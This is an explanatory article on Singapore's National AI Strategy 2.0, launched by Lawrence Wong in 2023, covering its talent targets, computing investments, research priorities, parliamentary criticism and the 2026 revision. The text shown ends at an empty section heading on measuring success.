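# Lawrence Wong's launch of Singapore's National AI Strategy 2.0 in December 2023

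## The launch and what the strategy contains

Lawrence Wong, then Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Finance, launched Singapore's second National AI Strategy (NAIS 2.0) on 4 December 2023. He became Prime Minister in May 2024 and now chairs the council that directs the policy. The strategy is the government's plan for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence over three to five years. Its fifteen commitments range from recruiting researchers and securing AI chips to updating the country's guidance on responsible use.

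NAIS 2.0 took the place of a first strategy from November 2019. According to *Hungary and AI* (2025), a paper that compares Hungarian and Singaporean policy, the same office under the Prime Minister drew up both. In 2019 the government had picked a few national AI projects in fields such as education, healthcare and security, largely to demonstrate that the technology was useful. The press release for the 2023 launch, MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023), gave the "remarkable breakthroughs" since then as the reason for a new plan. (MDDI is the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, which in 2023 still went by the name Ministry of Communications and Information.)

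### The speech

Wong spoke at the opening dinner of the first Singapore Conference on AI, in the National Gallery, to more than 100 experts from universities, companies and governments. The conference ran until 6 December, and its organisers wanted about 40 of them to agree on the critical questions that AI research still has to answer. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for AI policy, had welcomed the delegates the same day. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Conference*, Teo (2023) acknowledged that AI conferences were by then "a dime a dozen". Singapore hoped to hire people in Wong's audience, and he told the top researchers there that he would like to "continue the conversations" with any who were interested.

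Wong (2023), in *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, began by saying that AI had so far mainly been pattern recognition, but that systems able to act and carry out transactions would follow, and in time machines with human-level abilities and even a capacity for self-awareness. He compared AI to the fire that Prometheus gave to humanity, a tool that people had to master. Singapore already used AI, he said, for diagnosis in healthcare, fraud detection in finance, and drafting replies to the public's queries in the civil service. He recalled the 2019 strategy and the Model AI Governance Framework, Singapore's voluntary guidance on responsible AI, before announcing the new strategy and thanking the more than 300 experts and organisations that officials had consulted.

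In the second half of the speech, Wong began with talent and a target of 15,000 AI practitioners. He then said he wanted more companies to set up AI Centres of Excellence, units that develop AI products and skills beyond single projects. He narrowed research to three themes (responsible, resource-efficient and reasoning AI) and conceded that Singapore could not match the major powers in raw computing capacity. He spoke at length about risk, rejecting both a hands-off approach and early strict regulation. He ended with international cooperation and the hope of earning Singapore "a place amongst the pace-setters in AI".

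Most of the programme rests on one argument. AI will "fundamentally reshape our way of life" in every society, so a country that declines to take part will still be disrupted. Wong left this last step unspoken, but the argument depends on it. Taking part is hard because every leading city wants to be an AI hub, and the competition will only get tougher. Singapore, "a tiny little island, with no natural resources", cannot win on size or public money. It can offer a highly skilled workforce, a well-connected society and a trusted ecosystem "where things work". It should therefore focus where those strengths count: a few research themes, a small number of exceptional people, and industries where it already operates at a high level.

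There was some evidence for Wong's point about trust. *Perspectives on Singapore's AI Evolution*, a report by the Singapore polling firm Blackbox, found that 78% of respondents put the government among their three most trusted providers of digital services, though 36% also expected AI to make their data more vulnerable. Wong's reasoning seems sound as a case for using AI widely, but it is weaker as a case for becoming a hub, because other small, rich, orderly countries can make much the same offer. Public trust also probably helps a hospital deploy a diagnostic tool more than it helps a laboratory invent a new kind of model, since the laboratory mostly needs chips, money and researchers. Wong responded to that worry by saying that a handful of top people can have "an outsized impact", but he offered no evidence for this in the speech.

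### The slogan, the goals and the three shifts

The government summed up its vision as "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World". "The World" refers to problems that other countries share, and officials gave population health and climate change as examples. For Singapore itself, they wanted AI to be "the great equaliser", equipping ordinary workers and small firms as well as large ones. The full text, the Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), commits officials to managing a small stock of AI chips and opening some government data for projects that serve the public good, including ones with little commercial appeal. Officials did not define "public good". HR Asia's *Singapore aims to become the place where world’s best AI talents gather*, a news report on the launch, pointed out that they also had not specified which data they would release.

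Two goals follow from the slogan. Under "excellence", Singapore is to develop selected "peaks" in AI, fields in which it can advance the technology and earn the most from it. Under "empowerment", individuals, businesses and communities are to learn to use AI "with confidence, discernment, and trust". The goals compete when money is short, because the first concentrates resources and the second spreads them. The government did not say how it would balance them.

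The strategy also announces three shifts away from the approach of 2019. Their wording appears in *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), the entry that Singapore's representative filed in the OECD's database of AI policies:

- **From opportunity to necessity.** People "must know AI", where earlier it was merely good to have. The country needs technical experts and also capable users.
- **From local to global.** Singaporean firms and researchers should aim to lead the world, and should work with the best foreign networks on problems such as energy use, data and ethics.
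- **From projects to systems.** Flagship projects give way to work on the whole set of conditions, from infrastructure to skills, that lets many organisations use AI at scale.

Officials justified the shifts partly by arguing that AI had become more powerful, easier to obtain and more worrying. They also cited competition, writing that a few companies and countries held most of the talent and resources and that other small states were moving quickly to attract both.

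The first shift comes from the strategy itself, though some press accounts credited it to Wong personally. HRM Asia's *Singapore revamps national AI strategy for global leadership* quoted him as declaring that AI was "no longer a luxury but a necessity for all". The official transcript of his speech does not contain the word "necessity", and its closest phrase is a promise of "necessary guard rails". However, the transcript may not match every word he spoke or released that evening. HR Asia quoted two remarks that are missing from it, one of them about "what it means to be human", and HRM Asia's quotation on computing power differs slightly from the official version. Reporters may have worked from an advance text. Wong may therefore have used the word somewhere, but the published speech does not support attributing it to him.

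### Systems, enablers and actions

The government divided the work into three "systems" containing ten "enablers", or areas of work, with fifteen numbered "actions" under the enablers. The table shortens the wording of the actions. Smart Nation Singapore's *Harnessing AI for the public good*, an official one-page summary, has the same list. "Creators" are top researchers and inventors, "practitioners" are the engineers and data scientists who build AI systems, and "compute" means the specialised chips and data centres that AI models need.

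| System | Enabler | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Activity Drivers | Industry | 1. Anchor AI Centres of Excellence in companies and sectors<br>2. Strengthen the start-up ecosystem |
| | Government | 3. Improve public service productivity |
| | Research | 4. Update national AI research plans |
| People and Communities | Talent | 5. Attract top AI creators<br>6. Raise the pool of AI practitioners to 15,000 |
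| | Capabilities | 7. Intensify AI adoption by enterprises<br>8. Train workers sector by sector |
| | Placemaking | 9. Establish an "iconic" AI site |
| Infrastructure and Environment | Compute | 10. Significantly increase high-performance compute |
| | Data | 11. Build data services and privacy-enhancing technologies<br>12. Unlock government data for the public good |
| | Trusted Environment | 13. Ensure fit-for-purpose regulation<br>14. Raise the baseline for security and resilience |
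| | Leader in Thought and Action | 15. Establish Singapore as an international partner on AI |

Action 9 illustrates how the strategy is organised into systems, enablers, actions and measures. It belongs to the People and Communities system, which starts from the idea that close-knit groups of experts drive innovation. The enabler, Placemaking, applies this idea to buildings. Officials observed that in San Francisco people from every part of the AI business work near one another, and that their presence attracts more people and capital. Action 9 therefore calls for a dedicated site where creators and practitioners can meet. The measures under it were to fit out purpose-built spaces, open them to entrepreneurs, engineers, apprentices, students and visiting researchers, and plan the place with the people who would use it.

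The government began with a pilot, a co-working space called Lorong AI (*lorong* is Malay for lane). In its 2026 revision of the strategy, the government counted more than 150 events and 4,000 attendees in the first year. A second site opened in early 2026 in One-North, a research and business district where a full AI park, Kampong AI, is also planned. The strategy led fairly directly to a working place, but it is harder to tell whether that place has the benefits attributed to San Francisco's density. Officials credit Lorong AI with "numerous cross-sector collaborations" but give no count of them, and attendance is a poor measure of collaboration.

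Of the strategy's fifteen actions, only Action 6 has a numerical target. The other fourteen are instructions for agencies to attract, strengthen, improve or intensify something, without specifying how much.

### How others received it

The news agencies led with the target of tripling Singapore's AI workforce to 15,000. Bloomberg's four-paragraph item, *Singapore Aims to Triple AI Workforce to 15,000, Wong Says* (2023), put it in the headline and first sentence. Fanny Potkin of Reuters also opened with the target, then moved to the plans for chips and start-ups.

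The Tony Blair Institute's *From Strategy to Synergy* (2023) praised Singapore for moving from trials in specific testbeds to treating AI as a technology for all sectors, and thought other governments could learn from it. The paper called the 2019 strategy "largely successful", citing two international rankings in which Singapore had come second and third. Such rankings compare countries' general readiness and capacity, so they are weak evidence of what one strategy achieved. The International Science Council (2026) similarly described the change as a move from flagship projects to AI across the whole economy. Both descriptions are close to the government's own, "projects to systems".

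Several of the people who welcomed the plan had a stake in it. In a Straits Times report that the Economic Development Board (EDB) republished, Simon Chesterman, senior director of AI governance at the national AI programme, AI Singapore, praised the plan's "whole-of-government, whole-of-economy approach". In the same report, Singapore Airlines looked forward to a possible centre of excellence for air transport. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, visited two days after the launch and said he loved the ambition to be a world leader. Nvidia was planning large investments in the country, and Potkin noted that $2.7 billion of the company's latest quarterly revenue came from there.

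Published criticism from the first months is scarce. In January 2024, two members of the governing party submitted written questions in Parliament. One, Yip Hon Weng, asked how the government would win public trust given the disputes over ethics and copyright, and whether it would strengthen the rules before carrying out the strategy. The government answered in MDDI's *MCI's response to PQ on Public Trust in AI* (2024) that it would keep reviewing its rules while it implemented the plan. The other question was about the electricity that more computing would consume, and the government replied in MDDI's *MCI's Response to PQ on National AI Strategy vs Energy* (2024).

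The only detailed dissent came on 5 February 2024 from Gerald Giam, a member of the opposition Workers' Party. In *Global leadership in AI*, Giam (2024) objected that the government was only creating good conditions for AI and making its own agencies more efficient. He argued that this would not produce a world-leading industry because Singapore has a small home market and a limited private sector. He wanted Singapore to make bets, or "moonshots", comparable to Taiwan's backing of the chipmaker TSMC, through a new state-owned company. Each bet would have to benefit Singaporeans, have export potential, fill a real gap in the world market, have lasting protection against the technology giants and enter a field ripe for disruption. Giam thought healthcare met all five criteria, mainly because Singapore already gathers medical data on its whole population, which foreign firms cannot easily copy.

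The government replied the same day. In MDDI's *MCI's response to the Adjournment Motion on Global Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the ministry agreed with nearly all of Giam's aims but rejected his method. It argued that governments cannot pick winners in a technology that moves this fast, and that many projects across many fields give better odds than one or two symbolic ones. It also said that a single generative model cost companies "tens of billions of US dollars", so a state that built its own could afford very few. The argument for spreading risk is good, but the one about cost is weaker because the ministry gave no source for the figure. It also took Giam to be proposing that Singapore build a model at scale using only its own data, when his example was a specialised medical model. The ministry promised details in the coming budget debates but otherwise left his complaint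 about the missing outcomes for each industry largely unanswered.

### The National AI Council and the 2026 Update

For two years the government continued to prefer many centres of activity. When asked in September 2025 about a national AI task force, MDDI (2025) said that NAIS 2.0 was meant to let those responsible for each field develop their own capabilities, and that it did not assume a centralised entity was the best way to do so.

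Less than five months later, in his Budget speech of 12 February 2026, Wong announced a central body, the National AI Council, which he would chair, and national AI "missions" in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare (Mothership, *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong*, 2026). The council is a committee of several ministries that sets the strategy's direction, commissions the missions and oversees their execution (Singapore Budget, *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage*, 2026). It is still not the state-owned company Giam had wanted, and the missions depend on private firms. But the government had named eight priority fields as examples in 2023 and now singled out four, which brings it closer to his view that Singapore should choose which fields to prioritise.

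The revised strategy followed on 20 May 2026. Teo described it as a "double-click" rather than a reboot, Mothership (2026) reported, and its structure fits that description. The 2026 Update keeps the slogan and all ten enablers, but renames Placemaking as Ecosystem Integration because officials now want to connect researchers, companies and agencies across institutions and borders as well as in one place. Ten "refreshed priorities", one for each enabler, replace the fifteen numbered actions. The government also expressed more concern than in 2023 that a small group of firms, workers and countries would pull far ahead while the rest struggled to keep up.

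Members of Parliament had again raised the question of measurement during the February 2026 Budget debate. Yip and Mariam Jaafar were among those who asked which figures the government would publish each year, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Budget debate MPs urge clear targets to measure impact*. They suggested the net number of new jobs, the time it takes to redeploy a worker and the share of smaller firms that have taken AI beyond pilots. The Update contains more numbers than NAIS 2.0 did, such as support for 10,000 enterprises over three years, but they are mostly counts of programme participants rather than the results the MPs had asked about.

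Wong's emphasis has moved in the same direction as theirs. In 2023 he spoke of dreaming big and joining the pace-setters. At a business conference on 12 October 2026, he said the aim was "a better society enabled by AI", not an AI-driven one, with adoption at a pace that lets the benefits spread widely (Devaraj, 2026, *S'pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*). He also said that students should keep basic skills such as mathematics and that employers should go on mentoring their junior staff.

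## The goal of 15,000 AI practitioners

Wong sorted the people Singapore needed into Creators, Practitioners and Users. He expected to recruit only a few Creators, and valued them mainly for the experimentation and high standards they would encourage in others. He called Practitioners "the backbone of AI" and said Singapore would "more than triple" their number to 15,000 by training locals and admitting foreigners. Users were firms and workers in every field, who needed to be confident enough with AI to work more productively.

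The methods differ by group. Under Action 5 of NAIS 2.0, the Government of Singapore planned a dedicated team to find and court Creators, who could split their time between Singapore and a post overseas. Teo (2024), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2024*, gave the example of Koh Pang Wei, a Singaporean researcher at the University of Washington. She would have liked him to come home, but she also saw value in his networks in America. She announced a visiting professorship for such people, and nine researchers held one by May 2026. That number is small, as Wong said it would be, and it does not show whether their effect has been "outsized".

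For Practitioners, the government promised under Action 6 to expand the AI Apprenticeship Programme, add training placements in companies, and remain open to foreign staff. Under Action 8, for Users, the agencies responsible for each industry were to design AI courses for its workers. They were to start from the Jobs Transformation Maps, official studies of how technology will change particular jobs. By March 2024, Teo said, 13 of the 16 maps dealt with AI.

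### The arithmetic

The goal to "more than triple" the number of AI practitioners to 15,000 implies a starting point below 5,000. The Straits Times report that EDB republished put the existing number at about 4,500, so Singapore would need about 10,500 more. That requires growth of about 27% a year over five years, or 49% a year over three.

The choice between three years and five therefore matters, but Wong gave no date in his speech. CNA's *Tripling Singapore's AI workforce to 15,000 not just about numbers* (2023) reported "three to five years", the same period as for the whole strategy. Teo gave five years in March 2024, and the 2026 Update also has "over five years". The deadline thus falls in December 2028 or early 2029, depending on whether the five years are counted from Wong's speech or Teo's.

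To reach the goal in five years, Singapore needs a net gain of about 2,100 practitioners a year. The best-known scheme, AI Singapore's AI Apprenticeship Programme, takes mostly people with earlier careers and has them work on real company projects under experienced engineers. It had close to 300 graduates by December 2023, according to the full CNA article on HR Asia. In a February 2026 parliamentary reply, MDDI (2026) put the total since 2018 at "over 400". That is about 50 graduates a year, or about 2% of the number needed.

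The government did expand the training. Tan (2025), in *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxEnterprise 2025*, announced around 800 further openings. The breakdown is in IMDA's *Industry Leaders to Accelerate Tech Adoption including GenAI* (2025), a release from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency that runs most of these schemes:

- 400 roles at companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Singtel
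- 300 places over two years in a six-month industry version of the apprenticeship
- 100 places over three years for existing practitioners who want to become expert model builders

The last 100 are practitioners already, so at most 700 of the openings can raise the total.

Most of the rest must come from universities, broader retraining and abroad. Singapore's six universities admitted 3,100 students to information and digital technology degrees in 2020, according to HR Asia. Five cohorts of that size would total 15,500 people, so the universities alone could meet the target only if about two thirds of those students took AI jobs and stayed in Singapore.

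Retraining operates on a similar scale. The TechSkills Accelerator, a state programme that trains people and places them in technology jobs, put more than 2,600 people into AI and data roles between 2016 and March 2023 (MCI, 2023). In January 2025, MDDI, as MCI is now called, reported that the programme had moved more than 8,000 mid-career workers into technology jobs in three years. That figure includes software and cloud jobs as well as AI engineering, but it suggests that adding 2,100 AI practitioners a year is within reach if a large share of retrained workers choose AI.

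### Who counts as a practitioner

Academics thought the target was achievable when Wong announced it. Chia (2023) reported their reactions two days later in the Straits Times article *Varsities, reskilling key to tripling AI workforce to 15,000*. Soo Yuen Jien of the National University of Singapore (NUS) said its computing school had more than 4,000 students at any time, and many of their modules touched on AI. He thought Singapore could hit the target in the short term. Boh Wai Fong of Nanyang Technological University called it "not impossible", given the number of courses and some help from foreign talent.

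Ben Leong, also of NUS, was more cautious. In the full article, which the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) reposted, he said "you can't churn out experts in a hurry". He expected most recruits to build applications on existing models such as ChatGPT, which people without deep technical skills can do. Harder work would need more training or foreign specialists, who were getting expensive to hire.

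Leong questioned what the 15,000 practitioners would be able to do, not whether Singapore would reach that number, so the two sides were partly answering different questions. If a practitioner is anyone who can connect a product to someone else's model, it is reasonable to look for them among Soo's 4,000 students, and the target is easy to meet. If a practitioner must be able to train or substantially adapt a model, far fewer people qualify and courses take longer to produce them. Adrian Goh, co-founder of the recruitment platform Nodeflair, compared the second kind of work to building a car engine and the first to fitting one into a car.

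Officials have never clearly defined who counts as an AI practitioner. NAIS 2.0 describes practitioners as technology workers able to "create, implement and deploy" AI systems at scale. Teo's description in 2024 left out "create", though she gave data scientists and machine-learning engineers as examples. Neither definition makes clear whether an ordinary software developer who adds a chatbot to a website would count. Lily Phan of the research firm IDC, whom CNA also interviewed, used a broader definition that included people who evaluate AI recommendations and make judgments based on them, which would cover many bank analysts.

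Deciding who counts as an AI practitioner has become harder since 2023, because AI now writes much of the code. In the 2026 Update, the Government of Singapore plans to train 40,000 technology professionals over three years to move from writing code to directing systems of AI agents. These professionals arguably "implement and deploy" AI, and if officials counted them, Singapore could pass 15,000 practitioners without adding any machine-learning engineers.

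### Progress since 2023

The Update reports "good momentum" towards the target and lists training schemes, but it gives no head count. The closest figure is from May 2025, when IMDA referred to a pool of more than 6,000 "AI professionals", as reported in EDB's *Singapore doubles down on AI with 800 new training spaces* (2025). If these are the same people as the practitioners of 2023, the pool grew by about a third in eighteen months. Growth at a steady rate towards 15,000 would have produced about 6,400 by then, so Singapore was roughly on course or slightly behind. The pool would then need to grow by nearly 30% a year to reach the target by the end of 2028. This estimate is shaky because it compares two round numbers that may be based on different definitions.

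Members of Parliament have obtained little further detail. In February 2026, He Ting Ru asked whether an extra US$50 million for AI training and research talent, announced in 2022, had met its objectives, and how the government had judged this. MDDI gave the number of apprentices and four research fellowships, but did not say whether the objectives had been met. It also said that over 85% of apprenticeship graduates had taken AI engineering roles elsewhere in the economy, while the rest had joined AI Singapore. Kenneth Tiong asked for the figures for each cohort, to check that AI Singapore was not improving its placement rate by hiring its own graduates. MDDI (2026) referred him to the previous day's answer, which gives only the overall split. An in-house share of under 15% does not look alarming, but the overall figure could hide a recent change.

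### From specialists to "AI bilingual" workers

The government has meanwhile shifted its attention towards people who are not AI specialists. According to GovInsider's *More early adopters of AI needed in Singapore*, Teo said at a Fortune conference in 2025 that lawyers, accountants and doctors should become early adopters and complement the 15,000. The title of Fortune's video of her remarks, *Singapore is upskilling 15,000 lawyers, doctors, and accountants in AI*, wrongly applies the number to these professionals. Teo first distinguished the two groups, but a few sentences later she too called the professionals "AI practitioners".

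By March 2026 the second group had its own name and target. Teo (2026), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, promised to help 100,000 workers become "AI bilingual", combining mastery of a profession with enough AI skill to change how they work. The Update sets a three-year period for this. Teo described an auditor with 27 years at KPMG who had built an AI agent to gather key facts from company announcements. The agent was faster than she was but relied on her knowledge of auditing to look in the right places. The effort starts with accountancy and law and will then extend to fields such as marketing and human resources.

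There is a good case for this shift. As AI tools become easier to use, knowing which problem to solve is probably scarcer than knowing how to build a model, and Singapore has far more accountants than machine-learning engineers. But "bilingual" is even harder to measure than "practitioner". Teo said officials still had to work out a "minimum vocabulary" of AI knowledge for professionals, according to BritCham Singapore's *Singapore to monitor employment, wage growth as it rolls out AI programme*. She preferred to judge the programme by whether the economy kept creating good jobs, a sensible aim, but one that depends on many things besides training.

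Early enrolment shows why the standard matters. More than 15,000 people had signed up for the accountancy profession's national course two months after its launch, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Singapore Advances Towards Building an AI Fluent Accountancy Profession* (2026). About 250 had earned a digital badge and almost 80 had finished the full 30 hours. It is too early to call this a poor completion rate, but counting enrolments would give a far higher total than counting finishers. In finance, 23 institutions have committed to train more than 80,000 staff by 2028, and more than half of their employees had already had the training when they made the pledge, according to Xinhua's *Singapore finance sector to train 80,000 staff in AI by 2028* (2026).

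The sharpest criticism of this direction came from Leslie Teo, a senior director at AI Singapore, the national programme. In March 2026 he warned that Singapore risked producing certified users of AI when it also needed builders, according to The Star's *Singapore must train more people to build AI, top official says* (2026). He said formal courses take so long to design and approve that they can be years out of date by the time they start. He also argued that a country with no builders has little say in how the technology develops. Many people do receive basic training: more than 105,000 took AI-related courses in 2025 with support from SkillsFuture, the state training scheme, according to Singapore's Ministry of Education's *Take-Up Rate of Skillsfuture-Supported AI-Related Training Course* (2026). Teo's warning makes the lack of a practitioner count more of a problem, though it does not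 mean that the bilingual programme is a mistake.

### Jobs and retraining

Wong's talent policy was also his response to fears about jobs. He said in 2023 that research, coding and writing had once seemed safe from disruption but no longer were. He expected large changes in people's roles but not "a jobless future", and he promised to spend heavily on adult education.

In 2024 Teo also made the familiar argument that workers lose their jobs less to AI than to other workers who use it well. This is a reason for each person to train, but it has little bearing on the total number of jobs. If one proficient accountant can do the work of two, training both does not save the second job unless the firm finds more work. Teo seemed to recognise this, since she called continued job creation the most important strategy.

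DBS, Singapore's largest bank, announced in February 2025 that it would cut about 4,000 temporary and contract roles over three years as it brought AI into its operations, and that it expected to create 1,000 AI-related jobs. In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Manoj Harjani doubted whether the people who lost the old roles could move into the new ones. The Star reported that the share of new graduates in full-time permanent work fell from 79.4% in 2024 to 74.4% in 2025. Leslie Teo linked the wider problem for young workers to firms hiring fewer juniors because AI is cheaper, though the survey figures alone do not show how much of the fall AI caused.

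Wong has since acknowledged the anxiety more openly. In his National Day message of August 2026, he promised to use AI to create better jobs and to invest in training "so that every worker can adapt, grow and thrive". The government would give particular attention to mid-career and older workers and help young people gain industry experience (Stanciuc, 2026, *Singapore's PM promises AI will lift workers, not leave them behind*).

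On 8 October, Wong told a business audience that Singapore would protect every worker rather than every job (Devaraj, 2026, *S'pore to ensure gains from AI rollout are shared widely*). Companies could still lay people off, but he asked them to do so only as a last resort, give notice, pay retrenchment benefits, and tell the unions, which would help the workers retrain. Unions also administer government grants for business transformation, and firms that take the grants are expected to reskill their staff. This gives the government some leverage over those firms, but less over companies that pay for their own AI. Notice and benefits also fit permanent employees better than people in temporary and contract roles, the kind that DBS said it would cut.

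## Computing power, research and company adoption

Chips were the second scarce resource in Wong's plan, after people. Developers train and run AI models mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were in short supply in 2023. Wong ruled out matching the major powers but promised to do everything possible to meet the demands of Singapore's own researchers and companies. That goal is modest enough to be achievable, but it is vague because the computing power they need depends on what they attempt.

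According to NAIS 2.0, buyers worldwide wanted the same chips, and the data centres to house them would use power, carbon, water and land, all limited in Singapore. Under Action 10, the government was to deepen partnerships with chipmakers and cloud companies to secure capacity within the country. It would allocate enough electricity and "carbon budget" to data centres that run AI, and later plan for centres powered by renewable energy. It would also use the small public pool of chips to build local skills, and it expected industry to take up most of the rest.

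Action 10 calls for a significant increase in computing power but sets no target or baseline, and Wong gave no figure in his speech. In November 2024, He Ting Ru asked in Parliament how much AI computing power Singapore's data centres held. MDDI (2024) gave no figure, replying that the amount changed all the time and depended on the workloads companies and agencies expected to run. Usage does vary this way, but the number of installed AI chips changes more slowly, and the ministry could presumably have asked operators for an estimate. Without a starting figure, outsiders cannot check whether the increase has been significant.

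### Public machines and private data centres

The National Supercomputing Centre (NSCC) runs the state's research supercomputers and officially launched two of them, ASPIRE 2A and ASPIRE 2A+, in October 2024. ASPIRE 2A has 352 Nvidia A100 chips and ASPIRE 2A+ has 320 of the newer H100s, according to NSCC Singapore's *New S$270 Million Grant to Boost National Supercomputing Infrastructure* (2024). The centre then expected its next machine in the second half of 2025. ASPIRE 2B arrived on 8 June 2026, at least five months late, with more than 1,500 Nvidia H200s. Its peak speed is 115 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations a second), compared with roughly 20 for ASPIRE 2A+. The GPU part of ASPIRE 2B ranked 44th in the world that month, according to NSCC Singapore's *NSCC's ASPIRE 2B Debuts at Rank 44 and 184 on TOP500 List* (2026).

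In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at National Supercomputing Centre (NSCC)'s Launch*, Teo (2026) said the machine was "nowhere near" the scale of the clusters used by the companies that build the most advanced models, though much larger than academic and industrial researchers usually get. Researchers could now train models in Singapore that had previously been too large, and run work there that they used to send overseas. She cited Mencast, a local engineering firm that used the centre's support to explore more than 10,000 propeller designs in days, when 20 had once taken weeks. However, the centre has over 700 active core users, so if several groups want to train large models at once, each will get only a limited share of the 1,500 chips.

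In the 2026 Update, the Government of Singapore reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS) would invest S$23.5 billion in its Singapore operations and cloud infrastructure by 2028, and Microsoft S$7.0 billion in cloud and AI infrastructure by 2029. Together, these investments are more than a hundred times the S$270 million grant for the new supercomputer. But the AWS figure covers operations as well as equipment, and Singapore's data centres serve the whole region. The investments are therefore good evidence that cloud companies want to be in Singapore, but weaker evidence of how much compute Singaporean firms can get, or at what price.

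The government also subsidises companies' use of private computing capacity, though this does not directly add any chips. Its S$150 million Enterprise Compute Initiative, announced in 2025, gives companies cloud credits, AI tools and advice through Google, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. More than 350 companies had joined by May 2026.

Land, energy and climate commitments limit both kinds of capacity. In its 2024 reply, MDDI said Singapore's data centres had more than 1.4 gigawatts of capacity and promised at least 300 megawatts more in the near term, an increase of about a fifth. Operators must apply for a share of new capacity, and officials weigh the economic value of each proposal against its environmental performance. The government also plans a Digital Infrastructure Act to raise minimum sustainability standards.

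These limits seem to have affected the goal. In 2023 the government wanted a significant increase in computing power and "localised access", while its refreshed priority is "sufficient access" in line with sustainability goals. It now plans to combine ASPIRE 2B with cloud services and partner centres abroad. That would ease the pressure on land and power but make Singapore's researchers more dependent on other countries' decisions about chips and data.

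Researchers clearly have more compute than they did when Wong spoke, but it is harder to judge whether companies do. Officials say access has improved since the "acute supply constraints of 2023", though some of the improvement may be due to changes in the world market. The Update doesn't include waiting times or the share of requests that the NSCC turns down, either of which would be a better test of Wong's promise than the number of chips.

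### Two different billions

In his Budget speech of 16 February 2024, ten weeks after launching the strategy, Wong pledged more than S$1 billion over five years for AI compute, talent and industry development, partly to "crowd in private sector resources", as TechNode Global reported. Two weeks later, the ministry's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) initiatives launched to uplift Singapore's economic potential* (MDDI, 2024) announced up to S$500 million for high-performance compute, presumably as part of the same pledge.

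A second, separate pledge of over S$1 billion covers public AI research and research talent from 2025 to 2030, with support from the National Research Foundation, a department of the Prime Minister's Office.

| Public commitment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 2024 | More than S$1 billion over five years | Compute, talent and industry development |
| Compute investment, March 2024 | Up to S$500 million | High-performance compute |
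| NSCC grant, October 2024 | S$270 million | Next supercomputer, training and partnerships |
| Enterprise Compute Initiative, 2025 | S$150 million | Cloud credits, tools and advice for companies |
| National AI R&D Plan, 2025 to 2030 | Over S$1 billion | Public research and research talent |

Adding up the rows would probably count some money twice, since the announcements do not make clear how the smaller sums relate to the larger ones. The sums are also commitments, and actual spending may be lower.

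### The three research areas and SEA-LION

Scarcity also influenced Wong's choice of three research areas in which he thought Singapore could develop a competitive advantage. Responsible AI research is meant to make systems safer, less biased and easier to audit. Resource-efficient AI research is meant to reduce the data, computing and energy that models use, along with their carbon emissions. Reasoning AI research is meant to improve models' grasp of logical and physical concepts and their ability to explain their outputs.

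Singapore is betting that a small country can lead in a few fields where having the most chips matters less. The bet makes the most sense for resource efficiency, because researchers with limited compute have a strong reason to economise and Singapore can use the results whether or not it sells them. But the largest laboratories also want cheaper models, so Singapore has competition.

The case for prioritising reasoning looks weaker in hindsight because it soon became a main area of competition among those same laboratories. They improved their models partly by using more compute for each answer. The government's 2026 Update lists resource-efficient and responsible AI among the priorities for its new research centres, along with agentic, embodied and physical AI (systems that carry out tasks or control machines such as robots). It no longer lists reasoning, and officials did not explain why.

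SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia, is probably the best example of how Singapore can compete. People in the region speak more than a thousand languages, but the leading models' training data is mainly in more widely spoken ones. AI Singapore built SEA-LION with partners including Alibaba, AWS, Google and Nvidia, and released the models and their training data for others to use. By May 2026 the government counted over 60 deployments, including in healthcare, education and finance. GoTo, an Indonesian technology group, built its own model, Sahabat-AI, on SEA-LION and uses Sahabat-AI to help its Gojek app process Bahasa Indonesia. A sister project, MERaLiON, handles speech, including local accents and mixed emotional cues, and developers have used it in elderly care and protection against scam calls.

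Singapore chose a gap that larger developers had left and worked with them to fill it. Google DeepMind, for instance, helps AI Singapore use its Gemma and Gemini models. This is much cheaper than competing with those models, and it qualifies the ministry's 2024 reply to Giam that a state could afford to build very few models of its own. But the advantage lasts only as long as SEA-LION serves the region better than general models, which keep improving. Regular comparisons with the newest general models, in each language and on real tasks, would be more informative than a count of deployments, which doesn't measure how many people use them.

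### Centres of Excellence and company adoption

Over 70 leading companies have set up the AI Centres of Excellence that Wong asked for in 2023. Under Action 1, a centre's role could include creating intellectual property, products and services, "beyond optimising business processes". Some of the companies do this kind of work. Sea, which owns the shopping platform Shopee, builds its own foundational models. The transport company Grab has developed an AI adviser for its merchants and a voice assistant that helps visually impaired people book rides.

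Other centres are closer to ordinary business use. At Carro, a used-car marketplace, employees build AI agents that simplify day-to-day operations. This may be worthwhile, but Action 1 was supposed to go beyond such improvements. The total of 70 centres is therefore a poor measure of how much new technology they produce.

The evidence is somewhat better for the manufacturing centre, which serves a whole sector and has supported close to 30 firms since September 2024. One of them, Sunningdale, worked with the centre on a system for detecting defects, and early trials pointed to annual savings of over S$150,000 per product. That figure measures a financial benefit, but it is a projection and covers only one firm.

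Adoption has risen quickly by the government's figures. In IMDA's survey, the share of small and medium-sized enterprises using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, and the share of larger firms rose from 44.0% to 62.5%. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Breakdown of AI adopting firms* (2026) reports adoption by 27.2% of firms with fewer than 200 employees, 54.8% of those with 200 to 500, and 76.4% of those with more than 500. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because they come from separate surveys that grouped firms differently, but both show a large gap between small and large firms.

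A firm can also count as an AI adopter while using the technology very little. MOM surveyed 2,560 private establishments between January and March 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Among Firms*, found that 28.5% of firms used AI in some capacity, but only 3.8% had fully integrated it into their core business processes.

### The dispute over measuring success

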